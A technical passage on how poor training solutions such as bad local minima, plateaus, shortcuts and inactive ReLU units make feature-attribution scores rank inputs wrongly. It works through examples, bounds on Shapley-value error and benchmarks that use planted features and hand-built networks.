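*Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) notes that the assumptions behind theorems about very wide networks often fail in practice, so researchers have to look for bad minima by experiment. In the paper's test on a network that solves a physics equation, training never got stuck in a bad minimum, even with a width of 5. Gradient descent did stop at a slightly higher loss than Adam, which the paper tentatively attributes to flatness.

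For large models the evidence is indirect, since it is impractical to check every direction in a space of hundreds of millions of weights. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 training runs of language models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. If bad local minima had trapped a random share of the runs, models of the same size should have differed clearly in quality. Only two runs stood out in accuracy, both at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their loss. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) examined runs in which the loss jumps and stays high. On clean text, none of 20 seeds failed this way at any model size studied.

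Neither study found the pattern of random trapping seen in the small networks. But runs with different seeds can agree and still all have high excess risk. In *PolyPythias*, every model performed no better than chance on four of the eight test tasks. The models are also small by current standards, and their training ended after a fixed 143,000 steps, whether or not the weights had reached a minimum.

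Training can also fail when there are no bad minima. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs through a tree of multiplications. For any target such a network can represent, every local minimum that meets a condition on the size of the weights is global, but training can still fail on the hardest targets.

### Plateaus and the order of learning

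Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how plateaus arise in linear networks with a hidden layer. They split the relation between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with a strength $s$, and followed the product $u=ab$ of the two weights that carry a pattern through the network. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and suitable starting weights, each pattern obeys

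$$\tau\frac{du}{dt}=2u(s-u),$$

where $\tau$ is a time constant that is larger for smaller learning steps. Growth is slow at first because the rate is proportional to $u$ itself. From a small starting value $u_0$, the learning curve is

$$u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0}.$$

The curve stays near zero, rises steeply and levels off at $s$. It reaches $s/2$ at $t=\frac{\tau}{2s}\ln(s/u_0-1)$, so a pattern a quarter as strong takes almost four times as long to get halfway.

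A pattern can combine several inputs. A fully connected linear network with a single output and uncorrelated inputs of equal variance has only one pattern, so the weights on all the relevant inputs grow together. Inputs form separate patterns when each has its own pair of weights, as in $\hat f(x)=u_1x_1+u_2x_2$, where the input gradients are $u_1$ and $u_2$. In this example, the target is $x_1+\tfrac14x_2$, the inputs are independent with variance 1, $\tau=1$ and $u_0=10^{-6}$.

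| Time | Score of $x_1$ (correct: 1) | Score of $x_2$ (correct: 0.25) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.00001 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.0001 | 0.062 |
| 15 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.062 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.129 | 0.015 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.250 | 0.000 |

Between times 10 and 15 the loss hardly changes, and a modeller could reasonably conclude that training had finished. The network already explains 94% of the variation in the target. The attribution is faithful throughout, yet $x_2$ has less than 1% of its correct score. The two inputs are in the right order, but in a real dataset with hundreds of irrelevant inputs, chance correlations could easily push $x_2$ below many of them. The problem is hard to detect from excess risk because $x_2$ is a weak input, and leaving it out adds only $0.25^2$, or about 0.06.

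Depth causes the delay. If each input has one weight instead of two, and the weights start at zero, the solution is $u(t)=s(1-e^{-t/\tau})$, so every input reaches half its final score at the same time. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) likewise reports that learning time in a network without a hidden layer depends only weakly on a pattern's strength.

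Saxe and colleagues found that a nonlinear network followed similar curves on the same task, but they expected the similarity to depend on the problem. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) give a more general account in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They prove that if a narrow network's loss has zero slope at some point, a wider network can compute the same function at points where its loss also has zero slope, and these are typically saddles. On a plateau, a wide network is near such a point and behaves as if it had only a few neurons. When it leaves the plateau, it behaves as if it had gained one or more neurons and moves towards the next saddle. They observed this in ReLU, convolutional and simple attention networks, though the same architectures can also learn smoothly from different starting weights.

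The training loss also plateaus in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained small transformers on algorithmic tasks. During the plateau, the models often had a partial solution, while the attention weights needed for the full one improved slowly without visibly lowering the loss. They also saw related signs, such as repetitive output, early in the training of the language models Pythia and OLMo.

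Networks are especially slow to learn inputs that matter only in combination. In a parity task, the answer depends on whether an odd number of $k$ relevant inputs are switched on, so no input is informative without the others. The example of two genes that cause a disease only when exactly one is active is a parity with $k=2$. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes earlier work in which standard networks needed about $n^{O(k)}$ training steps to find the $k$ relevant inputs among $n$, and the loss curve did not show their progress. A geneticist who stopped training while the curve was flat would get attribution scores near zero for both genes.

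### Simplicity bias and shortcuts

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to settle on an easy input and neglect a harder one. The network may learn to use the easy input first and never learn to use the harder one.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built datasets with 50 features and two classes. For one feature, a single threshold separated the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five bands, so a network needed several thresholds. Any one of the 50 was enough for perfect accuracy. To see which features a network used, the researchers replaced feature values with those from other cases chosen at random, much as permutation importance does. Scrambling the simple feature reduced performance to chance, while scrambling all 49 complex ones did not change performance. In an image version, each picture had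 a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck, and the networks used only the digit.

Whether such a network counts as a poor solution depends on how well the easy input predicts. In these datasets the simple feature predicted perfectly, so a network that relied on it had no excess error, and further training had little to correct. Such a feature is a shortcut, an easy cue that works on data like the training set and may fail elsewhere. A network that relies on it may even be at a global optimum on the training data. Testing on held-out cases from the same source can't reveal this reliance, because the cue works for them too. The watermark on the cat and dog pictures was a partial shortcut.

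Shah and colleagues also made the simple feature uninformative about the class in 10% of cases. This limited its accuracy to 95%, while the complex features still allowed 100%. The networks continued to rely on the simple feature alone, which in this case did produce excess risk. A faithful ranking would put the simple feature first and give the more predictive complex features nothing. Combining several trained networks did not remove the bias. However, the datasets were artificial, and the researchers only conjecture that the result applies more widely.

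The amount of data also matters. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the data, counting both the model and its errors. A complex feature lengthens the model, so it shortens the total description only when there are enough examples for its accuracy to outweigh the added length. The theory predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as the data grow, and networks trained on a partly artificial benchmark did so. In such cases the remedy is more data, and a better optimizer might not help. But *Sometimes less is more* cites work in which the simplicity bias of transformers was so strong that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which the transformers failed to learn at all.

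### How much of the claim needs a local minimum

Two networks that compute the same function have identical input gradients, even if one is at a strict local minimum and the other is on a plateau. The steps in the argument from a poor solution to a wrong ranking therefore require only that training has stopped at a function that depends on the inputs differently from $f^*$, whether or not it has stopped at a local minimum.

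Longer training can move a network off a plateau but not out of a local minimum, where restarting from new initial weights or using a wider network is the better choice. None of these remedies reliably removes a shortcut, because using the shortcut lowers the training loss.

How often the problem is likely to occur depends on the kind of poor solution. Bad local minima exist in nonlinear networks and trapped most training runs in some small ones, but adding a few neurons made them much rarer, and there is little evidence that they trap large models. Plateaus, limited training time and simplicity bias can make a network ignore an input even when there is no local minimum. The claim that attributions name the wrong inputs is therefore much better supported for poor solutions in general than for local minima in particular.

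## How a poor solution changes the ranking, with a worked example

A small example makes it possible to calculate exactly how a poor solution changes a ranking. Take three inputs, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability and independent of the others. The target is

$$y=x_1+3x_2x_3.$$

There is no noise, so the best predictor $f^*$ equals the target. The product $x_2x_3$ is +1 when the two inputs agree and −1 when they differ. It accounts for 9 of the target's variance of 10, and $x_1$ accounts for the remaining 1.

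### Two inactive units

The network has a direct weight on $x_1$, a constant, and two ReLU neurons, or units, that read $x_2$ and $x_3$:

$$\hat f(x)=ax_1+c+\sum_{j=1}^{2}v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_{j2}x_2+w_{j3}x_3+b_j).$$

It can fit the target perfectly with

$$x_1+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+x_3)+3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2-x_3)-3.$$

When $x_2$ and $x_3$ agree, one unit outputs 2 and the other 0, so the last three terms add up to 3. When they differ, both units output 0 and the terms add up to −3.

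Now suppose that both biases are so negative that neither unit is ever active. With weights of 1 and a bias of −3, for example, the sum inside the unit is $x_2+x_3-3$, which never exceeds −1. The network then computes only $ax_1+c$, and its mean squared error is

$$(1-a)^2+c^2+9.$$

The lowest value is 9, at $a=1$ and $c=0$, where the network explains 10% of the target's variance ($R^2$). Small changes to $a$ or $c$ raise the error, while those to the units' weights have no effect because the units stay inactive. The network is therefore at a flat local minimum with an excess risk of 9. Gradient descent cannot reactivate the units, because the slopes for their weights are exactly zero.

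Because the inputs are independent, the interventional and observational versions of the Shapley value agree. In the perfect fit, knowing only $x_2$ or only $x_3$ gives no information about their product, and knowing both gives its exact value, so the two inputs split the credit equally, with scores of 1.5 or −1.5 each. The table gives the average size of the scores.

| Network | Mean squared error | Shapley values of $x_1,x_2,x_3$ | Permutation importance of $x_1,x_2,x_3$ |
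|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect fit | 0 | 1, 1.5, 1.5 | 2, 18, 18 |
| Both units inactive | 9 | 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |

The second row reverses the correct order, but its scores are faithful to the stuck network. Changing the sign of $x_2$ or $x_3$ does not change that network's output on any of the eight inputs, while changing the sign of $x_1$ changes it by 2.

A network with one working unit falls between these cases. Suppose the unit is active only when $x_2$ and $x_3$ are both −1. The network's best predictions are then $x_1+3$ for that combination and $x_1-1$ for the other three, with an error of 6. This is also a flat local minimum. At this poor solution, the average Shapley sizes fail to rank the inputs because all three are 1, but the permutation importances are 2, 6 and 6, which is the correct order.

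### A proxy that the best predictor ignores

A stuck network can also give credit to an input that $f^*$ doesn't use. Add a fourth input, $x_4$, which equals $x_2x_3$ with probability 0.8 and $-x_2x_3$ otherwise, and give it its own direct weight in the network. The best predictor ignores $x_4$, because $x_2$ and $x_3$ already determine the product. With both units inactive, however, $x_4$ is the only available source of information about the product. Its covariance with the target is $3\times(0.8-0.2)=1.8$, so training settles at

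$$\hat f(x)=x_1+1.8x_4.$$

The error is $9-1.8^2=5.76$, and $R^2$ rises to 42.4%. The network predicts better than it did without the proxy, but its ranking is arguably worse, because $x_4$ now comes first instead of a relevant input. The geneticist's third gene was a proxy of the same kind.

Hooker and Mentch (2019) prove in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that the permutation importance of each input to a linear model fitted by least squares is twice its squared coefficient times its variance. This gives 2 for $x_1$ and $2\times1.8^2=6.48$ for $x_4$. The next table compares four methods, again using average sizes for the Shapley values.

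| Method | Perfect fit: $x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4$ | Stuck network: $x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, interventional | 1, 1.5, 1.5, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1.8 |
| Shapley, observational | 1, 1.14, 1.14, 1.2 | 1, 0.18, 0.18, 1.58 |
| Permutation importance | 2, 18, 18, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 6.48 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 2, 11.52, 11.52, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 0 |

The interventional scores are faithful here too. Changing the sign of $x_4$ moves the network's output by 3.6, and changing the sign of $x_1$ moves it by 2. In the target, changing $x_4$ alone has no effect, while changing $x_2$ moves the value by 6.

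The observational version puts $x_4$ narrowly first even for the perfect fit, because $x_4$ alone predicts the product better than $x_2$ or $x_3$ alone. By that standard, the stuck network's ranking correctly puts $x_4$ first but wrongly puts $x_2$ and $x_3$ below $x_1$. Conditional permutation importance assigns the proxy no importance in either network, but it also fails to identify $x_2$ and $x_3$ in the stuck one.

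### How likely training is to end there

Both stuck networks compute the best linear predictor from their inputs. In *Are ResNets Provably Better than Linear Predictors?*, Shamir (2018) showed that, under mild conditions, a closely related kind of network has no local minimum with a higher loss than the best linear predictor. In that kind of network, a skip connection carries the inputs past the nonlinear layers to the output. The example shows that a network can meet this guarantee and still rank its inputs wrongly, because a linear predictor can miss the two most important inputs completely.

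Training can reach solutions of this kind. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020), in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*, analysed networks with one hidden layer whose biases start at zero, a common default. All the bends in the network's function therefore start at $x=0$. If the data have a gap around zero, gradient descent may never move a bend past a data point, so the network fits one straight line to the negative inputs and another to the positive ones. For a large class of datasets, the probability of this outcome approaches one as the network and the sample both grow at suitable rates. The theorem covers a single input, or several that all lie along one line, so it doesn't involve a ranking. They also saw similar behaviour in experiments with some multi-dimensional data.

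Learning $x_2x_3$ by itself is the classic XOR problem. Brutzkus and Globerson (2018), in *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?*, trained ReLU networks on it with gradient descent and the hinge loss, a loss for classification. The smallest network of their design that can solve the problem has four units. They prove that, with probability at least 75%, this network still gets at least one of the four input combinations wrong after training. This happens because the random starting weights often leave a combination without a unit that could learn it. With more than 32 units, the probability that training succeeds is above 99%.

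The complete failure in the worked example is less likely because it needs negative biases. Without a bias, the sum inside a unit changes sign when $x_2$ and $x_3$ both do, so a unit with nonzero weights is active for at least one combination. For networks without biases and normally distributed inputs, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, prove that a trainable linear skip connection removes every bad local minimum with non-negative output weights. This holds when the target is itself such a network, with positive output weights and units that depend on only two directions of the input, and the trained network has at least as many units as the target. Without the skip connection, some bad minima remain however many units the network has.

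Leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a constant instead of setting them to zero, are a common remedy for inactive units. *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks* (2017) reports that in the setting it studies, bad minima occur exactly when some example activates no hidden unit, and never with leaky ReLUs. But the worked example, which uses squared error, still has a bad local minimum with leaky ReLUs. If the sums inside both units are negative for every input, the units are linear on the data, and no linear function of $x_1,x_2,x_3$ has an error below 9. The network is then at a bad local minimum when its output weights are zero. The minima that Yun and colleagues constructed also exist for leaky ReLUs.

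*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) studies why units become permanently inactive, mainly in networks that learn to play Atari games. More units died when a layer's inputs lay far from zero relative to how much they varied. In Pong, 3 to 6 of 64 units survived on ordinary screens, compared with 59 to 63 after Norton subtracted the average screen from every screen. This cause does not apply to the worked example, because its inputs are already centred on zero, but it is more relevant to uncentred real data.

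But a solution can be good even if many units are inactive. Norton's earlier Pong agents reached expert play with only 3 to 8 live units, after much longer training. A solution can also be good if the network has missed the global minimum. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2024) prove in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* that, when no perfect fit exists, gradient descent and Adam almost always miss the global minimum of very large ReLU networks, because some neurons are inactive from the start and stay unused. They stress that the error may still be close to the lowest possible.

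There is also evidence that bad minima are rare on ordinary image data. Liu (2020), in *Understanding Global Loss Landscape of One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks, Part 2*, checked for them on the standard image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found them almost nowhere once the samples activated some of the hidden units. The method does not cover the kinks of the loss, where bad minima could still exist.

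### A limit on the damage to Shapley values

For observational Shapley values, the excess risk limits how far the trained model's scores can be from those of the best predictor. Let $g=\hat f-f^*$ be the gap between the trained model and the best predictor. Under squared error, the excess risk is the average of $g^2$, and $\varepsilon$ denotes its square root.

Observational Shapley values are sums and differences of conditional expectations with fixed weights. This makes them linear in the model, so the error in the score of feature $i$ is the score that feature $i$ would get if $g$ were the model:

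$$\phi_i(\hat f)-\phi_i(f^*)=\phi_i(g).$$

To bound the right-hand side, suppose that the features in a set $S$ are already known and feature $i$ becomes known next. The expected value of $g$ then changes by

$$D_S=E[g\mid X_{S\cup\{i\}}]-E[g\mid X_S].$$

This change is uncorrelated with the expectation before it, so the mean squares subtract:

$$E[D_S^2]=E\big[E[g\mid X_{S\cup\{i\}}]^2\big]-E\big[E[g\mid X_S]^2\big]\le E[g^2]=\varepsilon^2.$$

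The inequality holds because taking a conditional expectation never increases the mean square. The Shapley value $\phi_i(g)$ is a weighted average of the changes $D_S$, with weights that add up to 1, so its root-mean-square size can't exceed that of the largest change. Therefore

$$\sqrt{E\big[(\phi_i(\hat f)-\phi_i(f^*))^2\big]}\le\varepsilon.$$

Over a whole dataset, a feature's average absolute score and its root-mean-square score therefore each differ from the correct value by at most $\varepsilon$. If feature $i$ scores more than $2\varepsilon$ higher than feature $j$, it also ranks higher under $f^*$.

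In *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove the bound for a wider family of scores. They also show that the mean squared errors of all the Shapley values add up to at most $\varepsilon^2$. Two scores therefore can't both be wrong by the full $\varepsilon$, and a lead of more than $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$, about $1.41\varepsilon$, is enough to guarantee that their order is correct. This threshold can't be lowered. If $f^*=2x_1+2x_2$ and $\hat f=3x_1+x_2$, with the same ±1 inputs, then $\varepsilon=\sqrt2$. In the trained model, $x_1$ leads by exactly $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon=2$, although the two inputs should tie.

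The bound can guarantee part of a ranking even when the network is stuck. If the target is changed to $y=3x_1+x_2x_3$ and both units stay inactive, training gives $\hat f=3x_1$, with an excess risk of 1 and scores of 3, 0 and 0. $x_1$ leads by 3, which is more than $2\varepsilon=2$, so it must also rank first under $f^*$. The correct scores, 3, ½ and ½, confirm this. The bound can't show whether $x_2$ and $x_3$ matter at all, because their scores of zero could each be wrong by up to 1.

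In the original example, $\varepsilon$ is 3 and the largest lead is 1, which is far too small to certify the order of any two inputs. The bound allows either order, so the ranking may still be correct.

The bound is useful only if the network fits fairly well. The same argument, applied to $\hat f$, shows that no score can exceed the standard deviation of the network's predictions. For a least-squares fit like those in the example, the variance of the predictions plus the excess risk equals the variance of $f^*$, so a lead above $\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ is possible only if the network captures more than two-thirds of the variance of $f^*$. The stuck networks for the original target capture 10% and 42.4%, while the one for $3x_1+x_2x_3$ captures 90%.

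The requirement gets stricter as the number of relevant inputs grows, because each accounts for a smaller share of the variance of $f^*$ on average. Separating 40 equally important inputs from irrelevant ones requires an excess risk below 1/80 of that variance, or about 1%. In genetics, where hundreds of genes may each have a small effect, the bound would rarely guarantee that more than the few strongest rank above irrelevant ones.

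### Why gradients have no such bound

A small error in a function's values can come with a large error in its slopes. Suppose that $f^*(x)=3x_1$, where the inputs now vary continuously, and that the trained network computes

$$\hat f(x)=3x_1+0.01\sin(1000x_2).$$

The predictions are never off by more than 0.01, so the excess risk is at most 0.0001. The gradient for $x_2$, however, is $10\cos(1000x_2)$, which reaches 10. If $x_2$ is spread evenly over many cycles of the cosine, its average absolute gradient is about 6.4, more than twice the 3 for $x_1$, so the irrelevant input ranks first. But its Shapley value is at most about 0.01 if the inputs are independent.

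*ARC* (2022), a paper on imitation learning, uses a sine wave like this to prove that the gradient error can be arbitrarily large however accurate the approximation is. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make the same point about the gradient of the loss. They also describe a problem specific to classifiers, which convert a raw score for each class into a probability. Adding the same function of the input to every raw score doesn't change the probabilities but can change the gradients of the raw scores in any way.

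The worked example with ±1 inputs has a similar weakness even when the excess risk is zero. For any $t$ between 0 and 2, the network

$$x_1+\tfrac6t\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2+x_3-2+t)+\tfrac6t\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_2-x_3-2+t)-3$$

fits the target perfectly on all eight inputs. Where $x_2$ and $x_3$ agree, its gradients for them have size $6/t$, which is 6 for $t=1$ and 600 for $t=0.01$. The data fix the network's values at eight points and leave the slopes there free.

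These constructions show only that low error doesn't guarantee anything about a network's gradients. A network with one hidden layer would need hundreds of ReLU units to follow the sine wave over an interval of length 1, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce such a network. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the gradients of normally trained image networks are highly structured, and suggest this is because these networks also implicitly model the distribution of the images.

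Integrated gradients avoids the problem in the sine example because its scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. With a baseline of zero, $x_2$ gets a score of $0.01\sin(1000x_2)$. In general, though, the straight path from the baseline to the input can pass through regions without data, where a low excess risk doesn't constrain the model's behavior.

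### Other limits of the bound

Interventional Shapley values have no comparable guarantee when the inputs are dependent, because they use the model's output on combinations of inputs that may be rare or impossible. In an example from Miroshnikov and colleagues, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly identical measurements of the same quantity, so the models $x_1+x_2+x_3$ and $2x_1+x_3$ make almost the same predictions. If each measurement has a standard deviation of about 1 and an independent measurement error of 0.01, the predictions typically differ by about 0.014. But the interventional score of $x_2$ is about as large as $x_2$ itself in the first model and exactly zero in the second. The observational scores of the two models are almost the same.

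Permutation importance has this problem too. In simulations, Hooker and Mentch gave five inputs equal weight in the target and made two of them strongly correlated. For small neural networks and random forests, permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other three, although all five should have tied. The ranking was correct for linear models, because a linear model fitted to a linear target remains accurate where there are no data.

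Observational scores avoid impossible inputs, but the bound applies to exact conditional expectations, which software has to estimate from data. Miroshnikov and colleagues knew of no rigorous error analysis for the usual approximations. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds that with an unstable estimator, a tiny change in the model's weights can make the scores jump. The estimation error adds to $\varepsilon$ and can exceed it.

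The bound also describes an average over cases. At most a quarter of cases can have scores wrong by more than $2\varepsilon$, but the error for a particular patient may be much larger. The bound assumes that new cases come from the same population as those used to measure the excess risk.

Another approach is to estimate the Shapley values of $f^*$ directly instead of explaining $\hat f$. To do this, *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) constructs a loss that barely changes when the fitted model has small errors. The error bound still gets worse when the model fits badly, so the method is better suited to correcting small errors than to making up for a network that has missed the main pattern.

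The most basic obstacle is that the excess risk is usually unknown. The bound still holds if we replace the excess risk with the total held-out error, because noise can only add to the error. That would have worked for $3x_1+x_2x_3$, where the held-out error is 1, but with noisy data the bound soon becomes too loose to certify anything. Suppose the true relation were $y=x_1$ plus random noise of +3 or −3. The best predictor would be $x_1$, with an error of 9 and scores of 1, 0 and 0. The network with two inactive units computes the same function, with the same error and scores, so we cannot tell from its error or attributions that it is stuck.

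## Separating a fault in the network from a fault in the attribution method

When a ranking leaves out an input that matters, the network may not use that input, or the attribution method may have missed that it does. Researchers study this problem with planted features, inputs they make relevant by construction so that they know the correct ranking in advance.

Suppose rainfall is the planted feature in the wheat example. The network has learned to use either rainfall or umbrella sales, and the attribution method is either faithful or faulty.

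| | Faithful method | Faulty method |
|---|---|---|
| Good network (uses rainfall) | Rainfall ranks first. | Umbrella sales may rank first, although the network ignores them. |
| Bad network (uses umbrella sales) | Umbrella sales rank first, which is right about the network and wrong about the harvest. | Rainfall may rank first by luck, which hides the network's fault. |

If the attribution method ranks umbrella sales first, the agronomist can't tell from the ranking whether to retrain the network or replace the method. A correct ranking doesn't show that both are working either, because a fault in the network and a fault in the method can cancel out.

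The same ambiguity affects benchmarks that grade attribution methods by whether they find planted features. If the network doesn't use those features, a faithful method will score poorly and a faulty one may score well.

### Fitting a known function almost perfectly

One solution is to train the network so well that it has little room to differ from the truth. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, did this with an imitation of a climate problem. The 458 inputs are sea surface temperatures on a world grid, measured as departures from the seasonal average, and the target is

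$$F(x)=C_1(x_1)+C_2(x_2)+\dots+C_{458}(x_{458}).$$

Each $C_i$ is a line with five bends that passes through zero at $x_i=0$. Because the inputs don't interact, the correct contribution of input $i$, relative to a baseline of zero, is $C_i(x_i)$.

The researchers generated a million samples, many more than real climate records usually provide. They considered it fair to judge the attribution methods against $F$ only if the network approximated $F$ very closely. After training on 900,000 samples, the network explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the other 100,000, while a linear regression explained 65%. The researchers then correlated the attribution scores for each test sample with the correct contributions.

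| Model | Method | Average correlation with the correct contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion, simplest rule of layer-wise relevance propagation | about 0.8 |
| Network | Input gradient, SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the input) | about 0 |
| Linear regression | Gradient times input | about 0.55 |

Gradient times input is exact for a linear model, so the linear regression's low correlation comes entirely from the model's poor fit.

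Some of the errors in the network's rows also come from the network itself. If it computed $F$ exactly, setting input $i$ to zero would change the output by exactly $C_i(x_i)$, so occlusion would have a correlation of 1, as would integrated gradients apart from small numerical errors. The gap between 0.8 and 1 for these two methods therefore comes from differences between the network and $F$. These differences can exist despite a fit of 99% because the inputs are correlated across the grid, so the network can shift part of one point's contribution to its neighbours with little effect on its predictions. Mamalakis and colleagues also note that perfect agreement is unattainable because the network only approximates $F$.

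The near-zero result for the input gradient has a different cause. The gradient gives the slope of $C_i$, but the benchmark tests for contributions, and where the temperature is below average, a positive slope usually goes with a negative contribution. The gradient can therefore describe the network correctly and still fail this benchmark.

### Accurate networks that ignore a planted feature

A network can fit its training data perfectly without using every planted feature if those features duplicate one another. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on only two images, one for each class. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left corner. The other had a circle in the centre and another near the lower right corner. The researchers intended both objects in each image to count as relevant, and the network reached 100% accuracy.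 When they tested it on the objects separately, accuracy was still 100% with only the corner objects but fell to 50%, the level of guessing, with only the central ones.

A faithful method would give the central objects little or no credit, so it would score lower on a benchmark that counts both objects as relevant. Yet the network was not badly fitted, since the corner objects were sufficient for the task. The experiment used only two training images, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

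Similar problems arise with graph neural networks, whose inputs are points joined by links, such as the atoms of a molecule. Benchmark builders often plant a small pattern in a random graph and check whether an attribution method finds it. Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, identified several reasons why this comparison can mislead, which Chaszczewicz (2023) summarizes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*

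If a network performs poorly, an attribution method may miss a planted pattern because the network never learned it. A faithful method can also miss a pattern when the network is accurate. To distinguish pattern A from pattern B, the network can detect only B and output "A" by default, so no faithful method will find A. The network may also need only part of a pattern. Conversely, a method can score well without describing the network if the planted pattern is easy to find without using the network, for instance because the pattern always consists of a point's nearest neighbours.

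When a heat map of a medical image doesn't match an outline drawn by a person, the fault may lie in the network or in the attribution method. Radiologists outlined the signs of disease in a collection of chest X-rays, and an earlier study found that heat maps from popular attribution methods matched these outlines poorly. Baniecki, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Be Careful When Evaluating Explanations Regarding Ground Truth* that such comparisons mainly measure the quality of the model. They trained a network to detect lung conditions, then fine-tuned two copies with an added penalty that pushed one copy's heat maps into the outlines and the other's out of them. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, which uses the last convolutional layer of an image network. The hit rate is the share of images in which the map's highest point falls inside the outline, and AUC measures how well the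 network separates patients with the condition from those without it.

| Network | AUC, collapsed lung tissue | Hit rate | AUC, enlarged central chest | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Maps pushed into the outlines | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Maps pushed out of the outlines | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.00 |

The attribution method, Grad-CAM, was the same throughout, so a low hit rate alone cannot discredit it. But the results don't prove that the networks relied on different parts of the X-rays. The penalty acted directly on the heat maps, so fine-tuning may have changed the maps more than it changed the evidence behind the predictions. The hit rate is therefore best treated as a measure of the network and the method together, as Baniecki and colleagues do in the rest of their work.

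### Networks with weights set by hand

Zhang and colleagues avoided the uncertainty of training by choosing the weights themselves. Their main network names the most common foreground colour in an image. It starts from a combination of two ReLUs,

$$s_i(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1),$$

which equals 1 if the whole number $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise. The difference $s_{N-1}(x)-s_N(x)$ is then 1 only when $x=N$. Three such detectors check a pixel's red, green and blue values, and a further unit adds their outputs, subtracts 2 and applies a ReLU, so that it is active only if all three match. Later layers count the pixels of each colour. Every foreground pixel affects the output equally, and the researchers know this without having to infer it from the network's accuracy.

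If a method fails this test, the cause is not a fault in the network. Integrated gradients and occlusion both failed with the usual black baseline but passed when the baseline was the images' true background, a very dark grey. Integrated gradients gives a score of zero to any pixel that matches the baseline, so background pixels can receive nonzero scores with the black baseline but not with the grey one. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but was often wrong about whether they raised or lowered the output.

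Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, also built a network by hand, which classifies images by logical rules about which shapes are present or absent. They argue that setting weights is simpler than designing a training set with no loopholes, because a trained animal classifier, for example, may rely more on the face than on the tail. They tested SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop, a version of the gradient that discards negative values as it passes back through the network. Both had a precision of 0.70 for pixels that raised the score of the correct class. For pixels that lowered it, precision was 0.47 for SmoothGrad and 0.44 for Guided Backprop.

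Hand-built networks only partly resemble trained ones, so an attribution method's success on one doesn't establish that the method is faithful elsewhere. A failure still disproves the claim that the method works on every network of that kind.

### Data that force a trained network to use a feature

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, still trained the network but changed the data. An earlier benchmark had paired dogs and birds with backgrounds that revealed which animal was present, and was based on the assumption that an accurate network must rely on the background. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those pictures could also be accurate using the animal alone.

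To rule this out, they took photographs of two bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the birds gave no information about the label. They then altered every picture in one of the new classes, for example by adding a watermark or blurring part of it. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of 50%, so one with much higher accuracy must be using it. More generally, if each label keeps its original value with probability $r$, the highest expected accuracy for a network that ignores the alteration is the larger of $r$ and $1-r$.

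Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy on test pictures. A faithful method should have given nearly all the credit to the region where the alteration appeared or could have appeared, even in pictures without a watermark, because its absence is also evidence. No method did so consistently. SHAP performed best, placing on average 69% of the credit in regions that covered 40% of the picture. To become more accurate during training, networks had to rely more on the alteration, but only SHAP's scores for watermarks clearly rose as they did.

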